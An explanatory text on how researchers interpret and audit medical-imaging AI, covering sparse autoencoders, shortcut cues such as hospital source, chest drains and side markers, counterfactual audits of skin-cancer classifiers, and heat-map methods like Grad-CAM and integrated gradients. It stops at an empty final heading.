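1. Researchers run many images through the network and record the values of every unit in one layer. These values are called activations. Each image, or each small piece of one, gives a list of numbers, *a*. In Witte and colleagues' study the list has 768 numbers.
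2. An encoder multiplies the list by a grid of weights *E*, adds a constant to each total and replaces negative results with zero. Its output, *s*, is longer than *a*; Witte and colleagues used 3,840 entries.
3. In a well-trained autoencoder most entries of *s* are zero for any one image, so *s* is called a sparse code. Researchers usually call the entries "features", in the hope that each corresponds to one property of the image.
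4. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the code. Each entry has its own direction, like the arrows above, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the entries. The result is the reconstruction, *â*.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to lower a loss that combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the size of the code.

In symbols:

*s* = max(0, *E a* + *b*)

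*â* = *D s* + *c*

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of *s*)

Here *D* holds the decoder's directions, *b* and *c* are constants learned in training, and λ sets how heavily large codes count.

The example of three findings in two units shows why the penalty helps. The X-ray with only a pacemaker has activations of −0.5 and 0.87. A decoder with one direction per finding can rebuild them from a single entry of 1. A decoder whose directions run along the two units' axes can also rebuild them exactly, but its entries are 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The penalty is lower with one direction per finding, so training moves the decoder towards the findings' own directions.

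The same penalty also introduces errors. If λ is 0.2 and each direction has length 1, the loss is lowest when the pacemaker entry is 0.9 instead of 1, so the autoencoder understates the pacemaker. If pacemakers and fractures always occurred together, the autoencoder would merge them, because one entry for the pair would incur a smaller penalty than two separate entries. Several of the medical studies replace the penalty with a direct limit on how many entries can be active at once, which prevents the understatement but not the merging.

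This procedure does not name the entries. *SCALE* (2026) expanded 1,536 pathology activations into 12,288 entries and treated each only as a "candidate" concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the code may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for.

### What researchers found in radiology models

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report. Their sparse autoencoder had 16,384 features, and for almost every one they asked the language model GPT-4o to write a description from 50 examples, half of which strongly activated the feature. GPT-4o then used only the description to predict whether the feature would be active in each of up to 200 new examples. The researchers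 scored these predictions with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the predictions miss active examples or include inactive ones.

Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which the researchers treat as no better than chance. The well-described features included a winding or calcified aorta, the placement or removal of chest tubes, and the use of the word "however" in reports. These scores may be too low. GPT-4o saw the text of each example but not the X-ray, so it could easily miss a purely visual feature. The researchers had also mistakenly set up part of the autoencoder in reverse, which seems to have made its features slightly less interpretable. But a high score shows only that a description predicts when a feature is active, and no radiologist checked the descriptions.

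Bouzid and colleagues then tested whether changing a feature changed the report in the way its name implied. They picked 67 features that looked promising, added each one's direction to the model's internal values, and generated reports for 7,906 X-ray studies. Another language model judged what had changed. For the best feature, 11.3% of the reports changed only as intended. Across all features, about 35% of cases showed no observable change, and unintended changes outnumbered intended ones. When the researchers strengthened a feature described as immediate notification of findings by telephone, the model added air around the right lung and fluid around the left to the findings in one report. The features affected the reports, but their names were a poor guide to how.

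In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI slices to train autoencoders to reproduce the activations of two large networks. One network, BiomedParse, was trained on biomedical images, and the other, DINOv3, on general ones. The share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoders reproduced (R²) was 0.89 to 0.94 for BiomedParse and 0.65 to 0.84 for DINOv3, depending on the autoencoder's settings.

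A high R² was little evidence that the codes were meaningful. The researchers also trained autoencoders on a version of BiomedParse with random weights, which had learned nothing, and R² still reached 0.915. Testing how well the networks recognised anatomy did separate them. The random network had an AUC of at most 0.65, compared with 0.91 for the original activations of both trained networks. The sparse codes lost more by this measure than R² suggests, as the best codes gave AUCs of about 0.82 for BiomedParse and 0.85 for DINOv3.

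Wesp and colleagues also report that ten features retained 88% of BiomedParse's AUC and 82% of DINOv3's. But guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would retain 55%, so the ten features kept about 73% and 61% of the networks' advantage over guessing. To test the names, the researchers took the 100 most coherent features of each network and had a vision-language model describe them. A separate run of the same model then picked the right description out of five for 70 of BiomedParse's features and 83 of DINOv3's, where guessing would get 20 right for each network. The images showed only normal anatomy, so the results don't cover disease, and the researchers did not test whether changing a feature would change an output.

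Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LanIC*, studied a diagnostic classifier for chest X-rays. They reduced 1.5 million candidate features to about 5,000 and rebuilt each diagnosis as a weighted sum of 20 to 50 of them. Such a short sum would be easy to read if the features had names, but the team had only planned to name them and have radiologists check them. The features also came from both the X-ray and the radiologist's report, so some may reflect what the radiologist wrote.

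### Removing named features from a pathology model

The best evidence that a model uses its named features comes from prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the architecture of its glands as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5, with 5 the most aggressive. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsies, then adjusted it using 812 tissue samples on which three pathologists had each outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. This let them name 69 features after six structures. A grading network then learned to assign patterns from all 2,048 features. It could also use the unnamed ones, unlike a concept bottleneck model, which must base its predictions on named findings.

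Compressing the tissue into a sparse code lost a good deal of information but little accuracy. The median reconstruction error was 16% to 27% of the squared size of the original activations. A network given the code scored 0.728 for overlap with the reference outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.742 for an identical network given the activations. On biopsies from another hospital, the network given the code did better on patterns 4 and 5.

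Zafeiriou and colleagues next set the named features for each pattern to zero and counted how many areas of tissue the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each with as many features as the named set and active about as often.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned to the pattern | Range for the random sets |
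|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

These results are for 100 test slides. On all 506, removing the pattern 4 features eliminated only 48.7% of the pattern 4 areas, so about half of the network's pattern 4 results did not need any of the features named for that pattern. The researchers matched the random sets to the named features by how often they were active, but not by how strongly. The 69 named features carry about 42% of the total activation in tumour tissue, so removing them may have a larger effect partly because it removes more of the signal.

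Zafeiriou and colleagues also tested whether the naming held up when the autoencoders were retrained, because Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds can learn different features. They repeated the naming in seven runs, three of which started from newly trained autoencoders. For five of the six structures, the named features located the structure with nearly the same accuracy in every run. For comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside the glands, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. The clinical concepts were thus mostly stable, even if the individual features were not. But the researchers did the removal experiment with only one version, so it is unknown whether a retrained grading network would rely on the same structures to the same degree.

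Witte and colleagues trained an autoencoder on prostate images, ranked its 3,840 features by how strongly they indicated which of two scanners had produced an image, and removed the top 3,500. A new relapse classifier trained on the remaining 340 had an AUC of 0.692 on the two familiar scanners, compared with 0.693 with all the features, and did slightly better on the unfamiliar sets (0.622 compared with 0.609). Many different selections of features can evidently support much the same prediction, as one would expect if the prediction rests on many weak, overlapping associations. A list of the features that mattered most to one classifier may therefore be only one of several that would have worked about as well.

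### From a named feature to one patient

When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the cribriform features in one biopsy, the probability of pattern 4 in an outlined region fell by 0.61. A pathologist can look at that region and dispute whether the glands are cribriform, which a grade alone would not let her do. A colleague would give a similar kind of reason, but the grading network had been trained from the start to read the sparse code. For an existing end-to-end classifier, a researcher would first have to show that the code captures what the classifier uses. Reconstruction always loses something, and if the diagnosis depends on many faint features, some of them may be lost.

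A feature can be active for a patient without contributing to her result. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* describes a test for this called activation patching, in which a researcher records an internal value from one input, inserts it while the network processes another, and checks whether the output changes. For example, the researcher could insert the value of a "consolidation" feature from a healthy patient's X-ray while the network processes the feverish woman's, and see how far her score falls from 0.87. Each component must be tested in a separate run, although a faster method uses calculus to estimate the effects. Because features interact, their separate effects may not add up to the whole score.

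A feature's name may also be wrong for a particular patient even if it is usually right. Zafeiriou and colleagues' cribriform features identified image patches with cribriform glands at another hospital with an AUC of 0.85. The AUC fell to 0.79 when all the patches showed pattern 4 and the task was to tell cribriform glands from its other forms. In the radiology studies, the names came mainly from the examples that activated a feature most strongly, but the feature may be only weakly active in a given patient. The name also doesn't explain how the network's earlier layers produced the feature from the image. A feature called "consolidation" might be active because of a white patch, or because of detector grain that usually accompanies one. To find out which, a researcher has to alter the image and see whether the feature's activation changes.

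## Misleading associations and how altered images expose them

Image grain from an X-ray detector is a shortcut if it accompanies pneumonia at only one hospital, because it predicts the label there for reasons unrelated to the disease. The training loss doesn't penalise a network for using such cues, so the network can use anything that predicts the label, whether it comes from the patient's lungs, the X-ray machine or the hospital's routines. A shortcut may also be easier to learn than the disease. For example, a metal marker looks much the same on every X-ray, while pneumonia varies in size, place and density.

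To show how easily this happens, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or avoided refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 paper, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate. Knee X-rays show no direct trace of eating beans, so the networks must have used something else that differed between the two groups' images. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, points to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers of the clinical site. Removing such cues helped only slightly, because the networks found other patterns. The researchers also trained a network to predict the year in which an X-ray was taken.

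### Recognising the hospital

The hospital an X-ray comes from can be strong evidence for a diagnosis. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks with CheXNet's design on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

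About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia, so being taken at Mount Sinai had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 for pneumonia. Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861.

A network can easily learn which hospital an X-ray comes from. The researchers trained one for this task, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital. A metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture was especially informative, but the network could identify the source without it. On average, any one of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image was enough for it to do so with at least 95% confidence.

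The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Patients within one hospital can't be ranked by which hospital they came from, so the network owed much of its higher combined score to telling the hospitals apart. On X-rays from a third institution, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815, with a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885). That set had only 39 pneumonia cases.

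To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
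| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on new patients from the same hospitals but worse on patients in Indiana. An ordinary test set would have favoured the network that did worst in Indiana, because the test patients come from the same sources as the training data and the shortcut works for them too.

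The same problem can arise when a network is trained at a single hospital. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency X-rays were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a pneumonia network could have improved its predictions by recognizing which department an X-ray came from.

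### COVID-19 from a side marker

In some early COVID-19 research, the source of an X-ray nearly determined its label. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) describes a study, first published in 2021, in which he, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such a training set. Every COVID-19 X-ray came from a collection of 408 images gathered from publications and other online sources. The rest of the training set was 112,120 NIH X-rays without COVID-19.

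A network trained on this set had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on images from hospitals elsewhere. Training on those other hospitals' images and testing on the first set gave a similar drop, from 0.995 to 0.70. Nine other network designs also did much worse on outside images. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) separately found high accuracy on sources used in training and poor accuracy on new ones.

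DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues. Heat maps often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. A heat map can't show what would happen if the marker changed, so the researchers swapped markers between images. On one X-ray without COVID-19, a marker from a COVID-19 image raised *z* from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the output from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had much less effect. Across 20 randomly chosen X-rays, swapping markers again had more effect than swapping random patches.

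Cropping the images to remove the markers did not improve performance at new hospitals. DeGrave suspects that the retrained networks relied on other cues instead, such as lung size within the frame or overall brightness. Cues overlapped similarly in the race experiments.

Better data helped more than cropping. The researchers assembled a third set, in which the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the second set, but a network trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on outside images, up from 0.70. Its AUC on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data was 0.79, so the ordinary test now gave a realistic estimate of how well it would do elsewhere. Some heat maps still highlighted areas outside the lungs.

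### Chest drains

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" were therefore taken after doctors had diagnosed and treated the condition.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a reproduction of CheXNet that detected several conditions, including pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. He then checked the pneumothorax X-rays in the test set and found that 80% showed a drain. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The positive predictive value, the share of positive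 results that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

An overall figure can hide this. If 80% of pneumothorax X-rays and 1% of the others showed a drain, a program that ignored the lungs and detected only drains would have an AUC of about 0.90. Its AUC would be 0.5 for patients who had just arrived at the emergency department, because none of them would have a drain yet. The real network had also learned something about the lungs, since its AUC was 0.77 without drains. But it did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger and have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

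Misleading associations can also make a network perform differently for different groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why networks that detect pneumothorax performed differently for men and women. The difference was significant in the original data, where chest drains were not equally common in both sexes, but not after the researchers balanced the data for drains.

### What external and subgroup tests miss

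External validation tests a model on patients from institutions that supplied none of the training data. It is good at revealing cues specific to one hospital but can miss cues that hospitals share. As Zech and colleagues point out, a network that diagnoses pneumothorax by detecting drains may do well almost everywhere, because drains are a common treatment for the condition. In DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 data, men were more likely than women to have the disease in both datasets, and some differences in patient positioning were also consistent across them. Part of the external AUC of 0.76 may therefore also come from shortcuts.

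A model may also perform worse at a new hospital because that hospital has milder cases or defines the disease differently. DeGrave and colleagues tested one of these explanations by counting an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, and performance still dropped.

Subgroup testing can catch what external validation misses, but only if someone has thought of the subgroup and recorded who belongs to it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find subgroups. Experts can list them in advance. For a hip fracture network with an AUC of 0.994, this showed that the network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. But such a list can leave out an important group. Reviewers can instead look for subgroups among the network's errors, as the radiologist did for drains, but they can easily overlook rare ones.

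Software can also sort a network's internal values into clusters and compare their error rates. For pneumothorax, only 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person reviewing the clusters could have spotted the pattern. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method did not separate the known subgroups. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), one reason clustering may fail is that training encourages networks to discard variation that is irrelevant to the label, so the property that defines a subgroup may be hard to find in the internal values. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that differences between demographic groups may arise because the groups have different diseases, so the study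 sampled the same mix of findings and labels for every group.

Researchers can also cover part of an image and see whether the network still performs well. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, used this method and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but no sign of them in the AUCs for detecting glaucoma in retinal photographs. The study cautions that a network may use the right region but the wrong feature within it, which covering the region can't reveal.

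### Altering an image until the score changes

A counterfactual image is a patient's image altered just enough to change the model's output. It can distinguish features that share a region. For example, the two networks discussed earlier gave the same score to a white patch with detector grain, but one used the patch and the other used the grain. Lowering the first network's score requires shrinking or darkening the patch, while lowering the second's requires only removing the grain. The difference between the original and altered images therefore indicates what each network used.

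Making such images by hand is slow, so researchers train a generative model, or generator, to do it. DeGrave and colleagues adapted an existing technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. Their generator takes an image and a target score, and returns an altered image. The classifier under study stays fixed, and training adjusts the generator to lower a loss with three parts:

loss = realism penalty + score penalty + 3 × similarity penalty

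The realism penalty is high when another network, trained to tell altered images from real ones, can spot the alterations. The score penalty grows as the classifier's output for the altered image moves away from the target. For the similarity penalty, the generator has to turn the altered image back into the original, which discourages it from replacing the patient's image with a different one.

The weight suggested for the original technique was 100, but the researchers lowered it until people could see the changes, settling on 3. They also made two versions of each image, one that the classifier scored as benign and one as malignant. For example, a skin-cancer app gave one photograph a score of 0.82, its benign version 0.08 and its malignant version 0.94. Comparing the two versions with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because a blemish that the generator adds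 to every image will appear in both.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave and colleagues used these images to audit five classifiers, first publishing the work as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The classifiers' task was to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. DeepDerm is a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier. ModelDerm is also an academic classifier, and a later version of it received approval in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps for the public. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller imitation of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

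None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 biopsy-confirmed photographs that were certainly not in their training data. For the audit, the researchers used 889 ordinary photographs and 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type.

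They then kept an image only if its altered versions passed two checks for all five classifiers. The benign and malignant versions had to fall on the intended sides of the classifier's cut-off, and two dermatologists rejected any with visible flaws. The final sample had 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, each with a benign and a malignant version for every classifier, for a total of 960 pairs.

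The same two dermatologists examined the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They each used their own words for the first 100 pairs. The team then grouped these descriptions into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. The researchers counted how often each difference appeared, and linked a feature to "malignant" or "benign" if it was stronger in that version at least twice as often as in the other.

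| Feature | Version in which it was stronger | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Recognised sign |
| Irregular pigment network in the lesion | Malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD (dermoscopic images) | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Possible sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
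| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in ordinary photographs | May hint at the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant (ordinary photographs) | Unclear: shadow, lighting or skin tone |

Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers therefore appear to use some of the same criteria as dermatologists. The classifiers differed more in how they used the surrounding skin. A plausible explanation for ModelDerm's unusual results on dermoscopic images is that its developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs.

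The dermatologists generally agreed with the classifiers about which version of an image looked more like melanoma. They agreed most with Scanoma, even though it was not the most accurate classifier. A classifier can change its score for reasons that make sense to dermatologists and still make more mistakes than one whose reasons make less sense to them.

The researchers could check the result for one feature, pinkness, without a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed formula and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the dermatologists' counts had suggested. The largest average change was 0.17, for DeepDerm. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the result for the same mole. A similar experiment with brightness gave results that varied with the method, so it remains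 unclear whether classifiers that responded to darker surrounding skin were detecting skin tone or lighting.

The images also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network, and the team's dermatologists said they would have wanted to biopsy it. In another false alarm, Scanoma's score depended partly on the lack of a prominent net-like texture in the surrounding skin, which a dermatologist would have no medical reason to treat as evidence of cancer.

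### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

Researchers can also change one thing in an image and see which scores change. In March 2026, *RoentMod* described a generative model that adds a specified disease to a chest X-ray. The researchers added one disease at a time to X-rays with no abnormal findings, then ran the original and altered images through existing classifiers that score many diseases. Adding one disease also raised the scores for others.

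A hospital might never notice this fault in an ordinary test, because if patients with one disease often have another, a classifier that raises both scores together will often be right. The altered images separate diseases that usually occur together in the data, which is hard to do with real patients.

However, the result does not prove that each higher score came from a shortcut. Fluid in the lungs from heart failure can look like pneumonia, so a careful radiologist who saw it might also consider pneumonia more likely. The generator may also have learned from real X-rays in which the two occur together, and so may have added faint signs of pneumonia along with the fluid. A classifier that the researchers trained with *RoentMod*'s images still ranked pneumonia higher when they added fluid.

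### What the altered images leave uncertain

A generator can make changes that do not affect the classifier's output. In the original version of Progressive Exaggeration, the realism penalty compared an altered image with real images that had received the target score. If real high-scoring photographs often contained a ruler, the generator could lower its loss by adding one, even if rulers did not affect the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing the altered images with real images of any score. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study, reports that eye specialists could hardly tell its altered retinal images from real ones, but a realistic image can still contain an irrelevant change.

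A generator may also fail to make a relevant change. DeGrave notes that designs like his struggle with large changes of shape, so the audit could have missed a classifier's use of a lesion's size. Features that were rare in the photographs, such as stitches, were unlikely to appear in the altered images. The dermatologists could describe only what they saw and had words for. The loss doesn't require every change that affects the score to be visible, so some of the effect could come from patterns people can't perceive, like those in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs.

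Several features usually change at once, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Colour was the only feature the researchers could reliably alter by itself. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to *z* for a dark lesion and 0.1 for bare skin around it, and the generator changes both in every pair. The dermatologists will record the two features equally often, although the lesion's darkness affects *z* twenty times as much. Their counts show which features tend to accompany a change in score, and usually in which direction, but not how large each effect is or whether the features interact. The two dermatologists mostly agreed on the direction of an effect but differed in how often they noted a feature.

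These problems matter less for an audit of hundreds of images than for a single patient. A patient's counterfactual image shows one way to change her score, and a different generator might find another. DeGrave recommends the method for large-scale audits but says it does not directly apply to decisions about individual cases. If the feverish woman's score falls when a generator removes the white patch from her X-ray, her doctor has evidence that the classifier used the patch. The doctor still doesn't know whether the patch is an infection, or whether a score of 0.87 is reliable enough to act on.

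## Heat maps on medical images

A heat map needs only a short extra calculation for each image, whereas counterfactual images require researchers to train a new generator for every classifier. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, calls heat maps the most widely used explanation method in radiology. Few researchers have measured how good they are. The review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021, in which 179 used some explanation method and only one formally assessed the quality of its explanations.

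Researchers can assess a heat map by asking whether it falls on the disease, whether it changes when the network changes, and whether it marks what the network used. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others, though people often assume it does. For example, a map can fall exactly on a tumour that had no effect on the network's score.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most common methods. It uses the last set of maps that a network computes before its final steps, because these still record roughly where in the image each pattern occurs. For every cell of every map, software calculates a gradient, which is how fast the score *z* would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. It averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map, multiplies each map by its weight, and adds the weighted maps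 together cell by cell. Finally, it replaces negative totals with zero and draws the rest as colour. If *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of map *k* in row *i* and column *j*, then

*α*ₖ = average over all cells of ∂*z* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

Suppose a network has only two maps. One responds to white patches and has an average gradient of 0.5, and the other responds to clear lung and has an average gradient of −0.4. In a cell over the lower right lung, the maps have values of 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and the software colours the cell. In a cell over the left lung, the values are 1 and 3. The total is −0.7, so the software leaves the cell blank, even though the clear lung there lowered the score.

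Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because they wanted to locate objects in photographs. If a picture shows a cat and a dog, the areas that count against "cat" probably belong to the dog. On an X-ray, the areas that count against pneumonia may be healthy lung, which a doctor would also want to know about.

CheXNet averages each of its final maps before the last weighted sum. In networks that do this, the sum of the cell totals differs from *z* only by a constant, as long as the software keeps the negative totals. The full map then accurately describes the network's last step. It doesn't show how the earlier layers produced the values, and each value depends on a much wider area of the image than its own cell.

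The maps are also coarse. By its last layers, CheXNet has reduced the image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. If the X-ray is 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm wide, and a tumour 1 cm across covers about 3% of a cell. Two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used have grids of 14 by 14, which would give cells of 2.5 cm. Software stretches the grid to the size of the image and blends the colours, so the map looks more precise than it is.

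### Integrated gradients

Other methods score individual pixels, which avoids the coarse grid. The simplest colours each pixel by its gradient, but the gradient can be zero even when the pixel matters a lot. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input does, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, a small change has no effect, so the gradient is 0, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

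Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the patient's image with a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of evidence and is usually black. Software moves from the baseline to the patient's image in 20 to 300 small steps, calculates each pixel's gradient at every step, and averages the results:

attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × average gradient of pixel *i* on the way from *b* to *x*

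Here *x*ᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the image and *b*ᵢ is its brightness in the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 between 1 and 2. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

The choice of baseline affects the result. If the baseline is black, any black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever its gradient, because *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is zero. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so the method may give almost no weight to the dark space of a pneumothorax even if the network relies on it. A white baseline has the same effect on the white patch of a pneumonia. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A black image arguably meets that description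 for photographs of objects, but it doesn't represent a healthy chest on an X-ray. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the choice of baseline an open research question.

Two reasonable methods can also disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose the output equals the strength of the weaker of two findings, whose strengths are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the weaker finding, while a method from economics gives each finding half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". They argued for integrated gradients partly because, they claimed, only it met certain mathematical conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to this claim, and they prove uniqueness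 under different conditions. Such proofs show that a method divides credit consistently, but they do not show that its scores predict how the network would respond to a change. An impossibility theorem for attributions puts that predictive ability in doubt.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. Human readers had marked the diseased area on each image. The researchers scored each map on a scale that reaches 1 if the map ranks every pixel inside the marked area above every pixel outside it.

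| What located the disease | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest heat map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average location in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI is a version of integrated gradients that scores whole regions instead of single pixels. It was the only method that did significantly better than the average location, which the researchers got by overlaying the marked areas from other patients' X-rays. That average is the same for every patient and doesn't depend on the classifier, yet it matched or beat the other seven methods. A method can therefore score well on location without using any information about the network.

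A faithful map can also get a bad score. If a classifier detects pneumothorax by the chest drain, a faithful map colours the drain, much of which may lie outside the marked area. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that a network might also use cues with no clear location, such as signs that the X-ray came from a portable machine.

Radiologists don't outline a disease identically, so Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured how well they agree. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others drew outlines for comparison. The researchers tested seven heat-map methods against the same reference. They measured overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the area that either covers, and hit rate, how often a map's hottest point lies inside the reference outline.

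Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). The difference in overlap varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, such as nodules and masses, but 56.1% higher for consolidation. The published version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), reports that the gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

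The classifier was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and wires, with an AUC of 0.969. But the overlap for these devices was only 0.163, and the hottest point lay on a device in only 35.7% of cases. The heat map's coarse cells could explain some of this. A tube 5 mm wide that crosses a 5 cm cell covers a tenth of it, so a map that coloured exactly the right cells would have an overlap of only about 0.1. The network may also have used something near the devices instead of the devices. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the network or the heat-map method is responsible when a heat map highlights the wrong place.

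### Maps from scrambled networks

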